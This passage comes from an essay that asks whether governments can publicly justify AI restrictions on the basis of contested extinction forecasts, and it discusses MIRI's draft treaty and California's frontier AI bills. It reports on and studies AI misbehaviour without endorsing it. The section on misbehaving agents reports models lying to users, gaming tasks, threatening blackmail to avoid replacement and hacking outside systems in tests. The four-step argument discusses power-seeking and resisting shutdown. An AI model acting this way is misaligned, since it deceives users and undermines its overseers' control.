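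The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Asked about the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI, including very low well-being or a major fall in population, at 40 per cent, and the sceptics at 30 per cent. They disagreed about when people would stop being the main force shaping events, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

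The institute traced much of the remaining gap to general outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals after humans reached most continents, and they put more trust in arguments with many steps. Rawls's burdens of judgment include differences like these, so the disagreement does not show that either side was unreasonable. The sceptics could follow and restate the argument, and they said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. A's case therefore seems at least partly accessible to them.

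*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar division in public discussion. The study used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme. It sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers. On extinction, 82 per cent of 9,182 pairs were contradictory, compared with 37 per cent of the pairs on employment.

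Disagreements about extinction came mainly from causal premises and forecasts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ over how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast are a poor sample of the public and a worse one of governments, and Koçak and colleagues compared interviews in which the speakers never answered each other. Still, the result is consistent with the institute's. It also distinguishes AI sceptics from climate deniers, who reject measurements that have already been made.

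### Whether a track record can decide

A and B might still agree to trust whichever forecasters have been right before. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

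Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. The most accurate forecasters were as worried about the long-term risks as the others, so A cannot use the sceptics' errors to show that its own 10 per cent is right. Underestimating how fast AI improves is also different from underestimating how dangerous it is. Superforecasters who answered a further survey after the tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070, compared with 0.225 per cent without that assumption. Faster progress should therefore raise their estimate, but not to the level of the concerned specialists.

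### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI extinction should not guide policy. Unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts, and they hold that it should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They ask whether a government could give people who reject its estimate any reason to accept it, and they see only three ways to do so.

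A forecaster could start from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always involves judgement. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, forecasters could compare its situation with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

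A forecaster can use theory to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Comparable models for AI depend on assumptions, for example that a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far weaker than the physics of asteroids, and note that these models don't address loss of control at all.

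Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only give a personal judgement and ask others to trust it because their past predictions were good. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting human extinction, which is a very different kind of event. They also make a mathematical argument about rare events.

Suppose that forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, even when the true chance is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events. F is the better forecaster, but it would take a very large number of forecasts to give F a 95 per cent chance of a better score. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below G's floor, and on those events the expected difference in score is tiny, while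 luck on all the others makes both scores vary much more. If the floor is ε, the number of forecasts needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident errors, and as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, which averages squared errors. With a floor of 1 per cent, that gives about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

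These numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the random variation would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough on the same assumptions. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster gives 1 per cent to three hundred unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecaster is probably exaggerating, because someone whose 1 per cent was accurate would see that only about 5 per cent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in saying that a tendency to overestimate rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". They are still right about reference classes, since a forecaster who is well calibrated about floods and coups may be wrong about AI.

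Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups already worried about extinction. Averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share, and the same is true of surveys of researchers. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics suspect the researchers who answer these surveys differ from those who ignore them.

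Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but put that possibility aside on the grounds that advocates of restrictions carry the burden of evidence. This is Benn's presumption against interference applied to probabilities. The presumption is less decisive than they suppose, because A's citizens can say that B is interfering with them by exposing them to danger.

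### Whether declining to estimate avoids the problem

A government that rejects a rule because nobody knows the risk still acts as if the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. As Kappel points out, having no policy is also a policy. A reader commenting on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could distrust all estimates and still say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. The question is fair, since their claim is itself a judgement about the same unprecedented event. But this reply shows only that B has an implicit upper limit on the risk, not that A's number is justified.

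The two sides can also argue about ranges of probability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies compatible with many estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is demanding because it rules out any policy that the lowest estimate doesn't justify. A less demanding approach is to ask how small the risk would have to be before a particular rule stopped being worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley observe in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it is often enough for a risk to exceed some low value, so precise estimates may be unnecessary.

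### A break-even calculation

Suppose a country of 330 million people is considering a rule that would cost $100 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Its government values a statistical life at $10 million, meaning that people would together pay that much for small safety improvements that prevent one death on average. For example, 10,000 people might each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. American agencies already use such values, and the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

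The rule breaks even when its cost equals the risk, times the share of the risk it removes, times the population, times the value of a statistical life:

$100 billion = risk × 0.1 × 330 million × $10 million

The risk that solves this equation is about 0.03 per cent. The rule costs each resident about $300, and what it is worth to them depends on the estimate they accept:

| Estimated risk of extinction | Who gave or might give it | Value of the rule per resident |
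|---|---|---|
| 12% | AI experts at the upper quartile | $120,000 |
| 3% | Median AI expert | $30,000 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster | $3,800 |
| 0.03% | Someone at the break-even point | $300 |
| 0.0001% | Someone who says one in a million | $1 |

People who estimate the risk at 0.38 per cent and people who estimate it at 12 per cent can both accept the rule. They share a reason, their own safety, so this is closer to a consensus justification than to a convergence one. Someone who estimates the risk at one in a million cannot accept the rule, and neither could a techno-optimist in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist and put the chance of doom at 15 per cent, they replied that the label would fit an estimate about a thousand times lower, or 0.015 per cent, which is half of what the rule requires.

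The result depends on how heavily the government discounts later benefits. The office that reviews American regulations tells agencies to try annual rates of 3 and 7 per cent. If the country pays now and the catastrophe would come in fifty years, the break-even risk rises to about 0.13 per cent at the lower rate and 0.9 per cent at the higher one. The median superforecaster could accept the rule at a discount rate of 3 per cent but not at 7.

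The value of a statistical life also tends to be lower in poorer countries, because people there have less to spend on safety. If B had A's population and costs but valued a statistical life at $1 million, its break-even risk would be 0.3 per cent. B's ministers could then agree with A's about the danger and still have good reason to reject a rule that A should accept.

### The disputed tenth

Everyone in the table also assumes that the rule would remove a tenth of the risk. Nobody has measured this, and the tournament did not ask about it. If the rule removed only a hundredth, the break-even point would be about 0.3 per cent and the median superforecaster would barely accept it. If it removed a thousandth, the median AI expert would be almost indifferent. If it made extinction more likely, perhaps by driving research into secret facilities, no estimate of the risk would justify it, and the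 person at 12 per cent would have the strongest reason to oppose it.

It is also unclear what baseline the tenth is measured against. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids, where one can estimate the danger assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of selling them. Some tournament teams gave successful regulation as a reason for low estimates, so a figure of 0.38 per cent may already include part of the benefit of rules like this one. A would do better to ask forecasters for two numbers, the risk with the rule and the risk without it. Both would be guesses, but they would concern the decision that A and B have to make.

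### What citizens would pay for their own safety

Even a low probability of extinction can support almost any measure if extinction counts as an infinite or nearly infinite loss, for example because it prevents trillions of future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes belief in God worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley agree that governments should not reason this way, although they want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Many people don't believe that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, and a policy based on that premise could require enormous sacrifices from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it in place.

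They rely instead on what present citizens would pay to protect themselves. They consider a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccine research, better detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as at least five billion deaths, by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Using a low value of $7 million per statistical life and discounting at 7 per cent, they put the benefit at $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive.

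This is a promising public justification because it appeals only to people's interest in staying alive and uses a method that governments already apply to roads and pollution. The AI part of the package is also cheap, at up to $10 billion by Shulman and Thornley's estimate. On their cautious assumptions, its benefits would cover its cost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. But funding research imposes much less on people than limiting it does. And by the same arithmetic, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth $33 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year, so the argument can justify very costly policies even though it leaves out future generations.

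A faces a further difficulty, because the value of a statistical life measures what people would pay to reduce risks they believe in. A sceptic who thinks the risk is nearly zero would pay nearly nothing to reduce it. When the government multiplies the value citizens place on their own safety by its own estimate of the probability, it respects their values but overrides their factual beliefs. Few drivers complain when it does this for road safety, because accident records support the estimate. For AI, the sceptic disputes the probability itself, so the disagreement remains, now over which probability to use in the cost-benefit analysis.

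### Acting when the justification is incomplete

A government might accept that it cannot justify the rule to everyone and argue that the stakes are high enough to impose it anyway. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, defend a version of this view for moral disagreements. They start from the idea that someone unsure which moral theory is right should judge each option by how good or bad it is under each plausible theory, weighted by how likely that theory is to be true. A small chance of doing something terrible can then outweigh a large chance of doing something slightly wrong.

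On this approach, governments usually have good reason to avoid laws that some reasonable people reject. Those people may be right, many moral theories contain a presumption against coercion, and a law that fails even a low standard of acceptability may be seriously wrong. Sometimes, though, failing to act is the greater moral risk. Barrett and Schmidt argue that a government with enough confidence that animals matter may have to tax meat if doing so would prevent a vast amount of animal suffering, even though some reasonable people think animals have no moral status. They therefore treat public justification as a weighty principle that very high stakes can override. Objections count for more when more reasonable people share them and feel them strongly.

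Much of this carries over to a dispute about facts. Decision theorists already handled factual uncertainty by weighing options by probability and stakes, and Barrett and Schmidt adapt that method to morality. Their standard for a reasonable objector, roughly someone with a significant chance of being right, also suits B's ministers. Barrett and Schmidt would give more weight to objections from a government's own citizens than to those from foreigners, partly because they think justification is owed especially to the people a law coerces. But a worldwide limit would coerce B's people too.

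The override is harder to apply to extinction forecasts. In the meat example, nobody doubts that people kill billions of animals, and the disagreement is about whether it matters. With extinction, people disagree about whether it will happen, since everyone agrees that it would matter. A's claim that the stakes are high enough therefore depends on the 10 per cent probability that B rejects, and B could also claim an override by citing the danger of a cheating tyrant.

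Factual doubt has an advantage over moral doubt because evidence can reduce it. Someone who denies that animals have moral status may never meet an observation that refutes the view, whereas the sceptics in the 2023 project named findings that would change their minds. If A overrides B's objections on the strength of a forecast, A should name such findings in advance, pay for the tests and let the rule lapse if the predicted evidence does not appear.

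## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: are abstract arguments accessible to the public?

A's 10 per cent is the conclusion of an argument, and B's ministers may find the argument easier to judge than the number. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put it to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and Soares is its president. In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building such a system. The draft, which no government has adopted, shows unusually clearly what it would mean to bind the whole world because of a theoretical argument about machines that do not exist.

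### What the draft would forbid, and to whom

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Other countries would join later. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows how much training would produce one, so the limits are well below the scale of the largest current models:

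- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, took about four times as many. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³.
- Anyone training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.
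- Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide would have to move the chips to a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.
- Scientists could not work on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments would penalise those who did, and inspectors might interview researchers and keep track of where they work.

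The limits on chips and training support each other. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an owner who stayed under the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

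Under the draft, members would also deny AI chips to countries that refused to sign. If there were credible evidence that a country was working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If B stayed out and a group of its hospitals trained a large medical model, members could treat the project as an attempt to build a machine that can destroy humanity, whatever the hospitals said about its purpose. A country that joined and then withdrew would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it later.

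Only the United States and China would at first sit on the council that approves amendments and appoints the head of the technical body. Scher and colleagues write that force must remain available even against those who "wrongly perceive" recklessly built superintelligence as beneficial. Some governments may be wrong about this, but calling their perception wrong assumes the point that sceptics dispute.

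### The argument in four steps

Scher and colleagues do not fully defend the claim that superintelligence would be deadly. They think it enough to show that developers are far from certain to succeed in making it safe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning more fully, although they mainly examine objections to it. Combined, the two accounts give roughly this argument:

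1. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals. This is a conceptual claim.
2. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain resources, keep running and prevent people from changing the goal. This is also conceptual, but whether real systems act on such reasons is an empirical question.
3. Present training methods do not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intend. This is an empirical claim.
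4. A system far more capable than people would defeat their attempts to stop it. This is speculative.

It follows that if developers use present methods to build a system far more capable than people, it will probably take control from them. People might then die because the system treats them as a threat or uses up what they need to live.

The story of King Midas shows how hard it is to state a goal well. He asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he could not eat. Modern training adds another difficulty. An automatic process adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model's behaviour improves, so developers do not write the model's goals themselves, and nobody can tell from the weights what it will try to do in a new situation.

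The argument has gaps even if all four claims are true. An unintended goal may be harmless, so the argument also depends on the assumption that a powerful system pursuing almost any goal without limit would leave people no room to live. And the treaty is urgent only if someone could build such a system fairly soon.

The book's conclusion also requires more confidence than the treaty does. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 56 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, will arrive at about 10 per cent for all four. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, that person would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of each step. Scher and colleagues say even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty, so a sceptic who refutes the book's near-certainty has not refuted the case for the treaty.

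### How to tell whether a reason is accessible

A reason is accessible only if others can assess it by shared standards. Badano and Bonotti explain this assessment using Vallier's idea that people are justified in holding a reason if they reach it without gross error. Their examples of gross errors include ignoring a counterexample to a generalisation and forgetting a value that plainly matters. An argument for halting AI that never mentioned the patients who might lose new treatments would contain such an error. Scher and colleagues avoid it by listing the treaty's drawbacks, including lost benefits and some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they think the risk of authoritarianism is greater without the treaty.

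The shared standards have to be fairly general. If people had to agree on exactly how to weigh every consideration, they would hardly ever disagree about a conclusion, and accessible reasons would be the same as shareable ones. Badano and Bonotti's other condition, that people agree on where the standards apply, is harder for A to meet. Immanuel Kant analysed concepts himself but denied that doing so could establish anything about God, and B's ministers might take a similar view of A's argument. They can analyse the concept of a goal as well as anyone and still doubt that this shows how an unbuilt machine will behave.

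Badano and Bonotti accept that their condition excludes many philosophical doctrines as well as theology. They suggest that philosophical analysis may have truly shared standards only in areas such as mathematics and science. This is a problem for A, since the first half of its argument is closer to philosophy than to science. But the condition applies only to the grounds of a law. Like Rawls, Badano and Bonotti let people use controversial reasons in public debate if they later supply public ones. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore argue abstractly in a book, but the treaty needs public reasons because it would bind people.

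According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *liberal politics and public faith beyond separation*, Vallier thinks that requiring accessibility fails to respect citizens' integrity and that intelligibility is enough. A's argument is intelligible, but so are B's reasons for rejecting the treaty, and on Vallier's view those reasons can defeat the treaty. Badano and Bonotti object that a reason justified only by its owner's standards is a private reason.

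### Testing the four claims

Here is how the claims fare as intelligible, accessible and shareable reasons, and against Rawls's rule on uncontroversial science:

| Claim | Intelligible | Accessible | Shareable | Uncontroversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not determine goals | Yes | Yes | As a possibility | As a possibility |
| Most goals give reasons to gain power and keep running | Yes | Yes | As a tendency | No |
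| Training does not reliably install intended goals | Yes | Yes | For present systems | For present systems |
| A far more capable system would prevail | Yes | Partly | No | No |

Anyone can test the claim about intelligence and goals against familiar examples. Some poisoners have been brilliant, and a chess program can play superbly without valuing anything outside the game. These examples show that great ability can exist without concern for people, but not that it usually does. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. One reader of a list of arguments published by AI Impacts argues that today's models learn from human writing and already understand human motives well, so fears of a machine that misreads a wish now seem dated. A can answer that a confidence trickster also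 understands people's motives, but B can reasonably ask how often training on human writing produces a system that understands people without caring about them.

The claim that AI systems would seek power relies on ordinary reasoning about means and ends, since a system cannot finish a job after someone switches it off. This reasoning has exceptions. For example, a system whose only goal is to translate one page has little use for a power station. AI Impacts also notes that the argument seems to apply to corporations, which gather resources and resist closure without wiping out humanity. Proponents might reply that corporations consist of people whom courts can punish. The distinction is fair, but it makes the danger depend on whether anyone can still control the system.

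The claim about training, applied to present models, should meet even Rawls's standard for public justification. Few researchers would say that developers always get the behaviour they want, and Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick leading models into giving answers the developers have tried to prevent. The case for the treaty depends on a stronger claim, that developers will not solve this problem before someone builds superintelligence. Experts disagree about that prediction.

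The claim that a far more capable system would prevail rests mostly on comparisons. People dominate other animals, supposedly because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate people. AI Impacts lists objections that need no technical training. Elephants are far cleverer than beetles but do not rule them. Human dominance may come from culture and shared knowledge, which people would keep, rather than from individual brainpower. Powerful countries have often controlled weaker ones without exterminating their people, and most colonies eventually became independent. B can assess these comparisons, so the claim is partly accessible. But A and B have no shared method for deciding which comparison fits a machine that nobody has built.

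The draft treaty defines superintelligence as dangerous, but this only shifts the dispute to what leads towards superintelligence. B can agree that a machine capable of destroying humanity is dangerous and still deny that a training run of 10²⁵ operations leads towards one.

B's ministers could probably accept a weaker version of the argument, that a far more capable system might have harmful goals and might prevail, because they would only have to agree that nothing rules it out. That possibility is a reason to investigate carefully and prepare, but a poor reason to bomb another country's data centres.

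### Economic models and other expert arguments

A could object that governments act on disputed expert arguments all the time. Central banks set interest rates partly with models that economists dispute, and people who have never seen the models pay more for their mortgages as a result. Rawls excludes elaborate, disputed economic theories, but Badano and Bonotti point out that this leaves it unclear whether the problem is the theories' complexity or the controversy over them. Complexity cannot be the problem for A, since most people could learn the four-step argument in an afternoon.

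Economic models are controversial too, but they are easier to accept because people can find out when the models are wrong. A central bank publishes inflation forecasts, and within a year or two anyone can compare them with prices. The bank can then reverse decisions it based on them, and in most democracies legislators can change its mandate. Nuclear safety rules, which Scher and colleagues cite as an example of governments taking small risks seriously, also depend on evidence that accumulates. Engineers can count failed pumps and valves even at a reactor that has never melted down.

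The draft treaty allows for some correction, since its technical body would test new models and propose changes to the limits, and members would hold a review conference every three years. But the treaty would last indefinitely, and the United States and China could each block changes the other wanted. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when researchers have a record of solving problems in aligning AI, meaning making its goals match what people intend, and there are strong controls on misuse. These conditions concern how well people have dealt with the danger, but a sceptic also needs a condition for ending the treaty if the danger turns out to be small.

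### What the sceptics argue

Some of the best-known objections do not dispute any of the four claims. In what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and lost privacy. They say it does this by encouraging investment, letting technology executives dominate policy and turning politicians' attention to the future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Academics and politicians have also signed warnings alongside the executives.

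Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that warnings about extinction have downsides, not that they are false. It does count somewhat against the treaty, though. The draft leaves existing models in use, so an enormous diplomatic effort would do nothing for the people those models harm today. A needs to explain why it cannot address both these harms and the risk of extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues also discuss the Argument from Human Frailty, which attributes the danger to human failings instead of to AI. Someone might use a model to design a pathogen, for example, or release a system without proper tests. The source of the danger affects the choice of rules, because controls on the sale of synthetic DNA might do more against a pathogen than a limit on training. But if people are reckless, that is also a reason for a treaty to restrict what they may build.

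The third objection they examine, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that people will have many opportunities to stop a dangerous system before it does much harm. Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. By the time anyone notices, developers may already have trained it, and regulators would then have to control every use of it. A simpler answer is that a checkpoint works only if somebody is inspecting the system and has the power to halt it. A sceptic who relies on checkpoints therefore has a reason to support inspections, even if they expect the inspectors to find nothing.

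In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts high estimates of existential risk in general and asks how valuable it would be to reduce that risk. He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose every century of human existence has the value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. If *r* is 0.1 per cent, it is worth nearly a thousand.

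Now suppose a policy reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and does nothing about later risks. It raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected ones after it. The value of the policy is therefore:

(*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2 per cent risk, because the level of risk cancels out. No policy that reduces risk by a proportion can be worth more than the value of one century. If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism about the risk makes it less valuable. Removing a tenth of a point is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2 per cent than when it is 20 per cent, because surviving one danger matters less if another will soon follow.

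Pessimists can avoid this result if the risk will fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period. Thorstad thinks the evidence for that is weak. The draft treaty assumes something like it, because it is meant to last until people can build superintelligence safely. But A does not have to settle the question, because Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and that claim depends on the huge number of people who might live in the future. A can argue from the safety of people alive now, as Shulman and Thornley do. Even in Thorstad's model, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's total value.

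More recent criticism concerns slower kinds of catastrophe. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems take over economic, cultural and political decisions until people have no influence left. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as passive. They include feedback that worsens the risks but omit feedback that limits them, even though people who lose work or power usually organise against whatever is taking it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

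This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend current trends. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the machine they describe would prevail by outwitting resistance, and it does not count against the treaty, which would itself be organised resistance. Jedlička also thinks that the mere expectation of superintelligence may cause serious conflict, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. If A convinces its rivals that superintelligence is near, some of them may hurry to build it first.

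### What misbehaving agents have changed

For many years the argument had almost no experimental support, because no system was capable enough to test it on. By 2025 Scher and colleagues could cite documented cases of leading models exploiting loopholes in their tasks and lying to users, although developers had tried to prevent both. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave models access to an invented company's email, and some models threatened to reveal an employee's secret to avoid being replaced. In 2026 the developers OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability.

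These cases bear most directly on the claim about training, because the developers got behaviour they did not want. B's scientists can repeat many of the experiments, and B's officials can read the reports of the intrusions. So A no longer has to ask B to accept on theoretical grounds that training can produce unintended behaviour. Badano and Bonotti's condition is also easier to meet, because nobody can reasonably deny that experiments are a suitable way to study how existing agents behave.

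The evidence on power and self-preservation is weaker. Models have now done some things the theory predicts, such as resisting replacement and using forbidden means to reach a goal. But experimenters designed the invented company so that blackmail was an obvious option, and the agents in the hacking tests were meant to hack. A sceptic can say that the models took their assigned goals too literally. That explanation is close to A's point about King Midas, but it does not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

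The incidents provide almost no evidence about the last step. B can say that human control worked, because people discovered the intrusions and could act on them. A can say that these agents got out even though they were far less capable than people in many respects. Neither reading shows what would happen with a system much more capable than the people watching it, and nobody can safely run that experiment. A could run smaller tests, for example by asking inspectors to contain a model that is better than they are at one narrow skill, such as finding flaws in software. If inspectors usually succeeded, A would have to lower its estimate, and if they usually failed, B could no longer call the last step pure speculation.

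Evidence could also weaken A's case on training, for example if more capable models broke their instructions less and less often in the same tests, including tests they could not recognise as tests. That would suggest developers were solving the problem as models improved, so it belongs among the findings that A names in advance.

### Dangers without precedent

Requiring accessible reasons does not, in general, rule out acting on an unprecedented danger before it is too late, though A might object that it does. The requirement is for shared standards, which people can apply without past cases of the danger. Governments agreed a protocol against blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, before such weapons were in common use. People knew what a strong laser does to an eye without having seen large numbers of soldiers blinded in battle.

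A claim about danger can be accessible to the public even if it is controversial. In 1974 two chemists predicted that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this, but the United States banned most such uses in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The prediction was accessible because critics could check its chemistry in a laboratory. Rawls's stricter rule might have kept it out of the decision because it was controversial, which is a good reason to prefer accessibility as the test.

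The complaint has more force against the last step of A's argument. If B won't act until it has accessible evidence that a superintelligent system would prevail, it may be asking for evidence that only the catastrophe could supply. But some measures hardly depend on that step. MIRI proposes to reach the treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, keeping track of chips, and studying how to verify limits. Later they would warn each other of large training runs, and only after that would they limit training. A can defend the early stages with what people already know about powerful and unreliable systems.

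Scher and colleagues warn that delay would make AI development harder to monitor. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If a cluster of 16 H100s is large enough to warrant monitoring today, then at this rate a single H100 would be enough in about two and a half years, and an ordinary home computer in less than five. Governments would then have to monitor private homes or give up monitoring. People who reject the claims about extinction can still check this trend, and it is a good reason to locate chips now, while they are few and concentrated.

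The ban on research is much harder to postpone, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. It is also the part of the treaty that interferes most with people who have done nothing dangerous and that depends most on the disputed steps. A's best course may be to start with a narrower ban on only those methods that would let developers evade monitoring, such as training one model across many small, scattered clusters. If B has already agreed to some monitoring for its own reasons, it will have a reason to protect that monitoring.

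## California's frontier AI laws: finding reasons that sceptics can share

If B can have its own reasons to accept monitoring, a law might win support from people who think it absurd that AI could cause human extinction. California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Supporters defended the 2024 bill largely as protection against catastrophe, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower bill that mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the advocacy groups Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both.

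### The bill that failed

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June 2024, begins with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The letter warned that people might lose control of AI systems, which could lead to human extinction. The staff wrote that the bill was meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

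The findings in the final bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), do not mention extinction. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. That is a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and roughly ten times what the leading models of the time had used. Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of these results if a model caused or materially enabled them:

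- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and from 2026 it would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent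 of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

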